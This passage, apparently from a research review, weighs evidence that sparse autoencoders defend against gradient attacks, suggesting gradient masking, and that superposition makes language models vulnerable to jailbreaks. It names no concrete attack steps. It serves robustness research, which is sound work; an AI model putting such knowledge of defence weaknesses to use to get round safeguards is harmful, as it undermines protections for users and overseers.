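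The paper also reports that passing a model's activations through a sparse autoencoder made gradient attacks stall. Many image defences that were later broken also stalled these attacks, so this could be gradient masking. Only testing with an attack designed for this defence can rule that out.

There is even less evidence that superposition makes language models vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small artificial networks and an image classifier. Shi and colleagues conclude from their survey that nobody knows how common the mechanism is in deep networks generally. They also describe conflicting measurements, and by one method of counting features, adversarial training can increase the number a network uses. None of these experiments changed the amount of superposition in a language model and measured whether jailbreaks became less effective.
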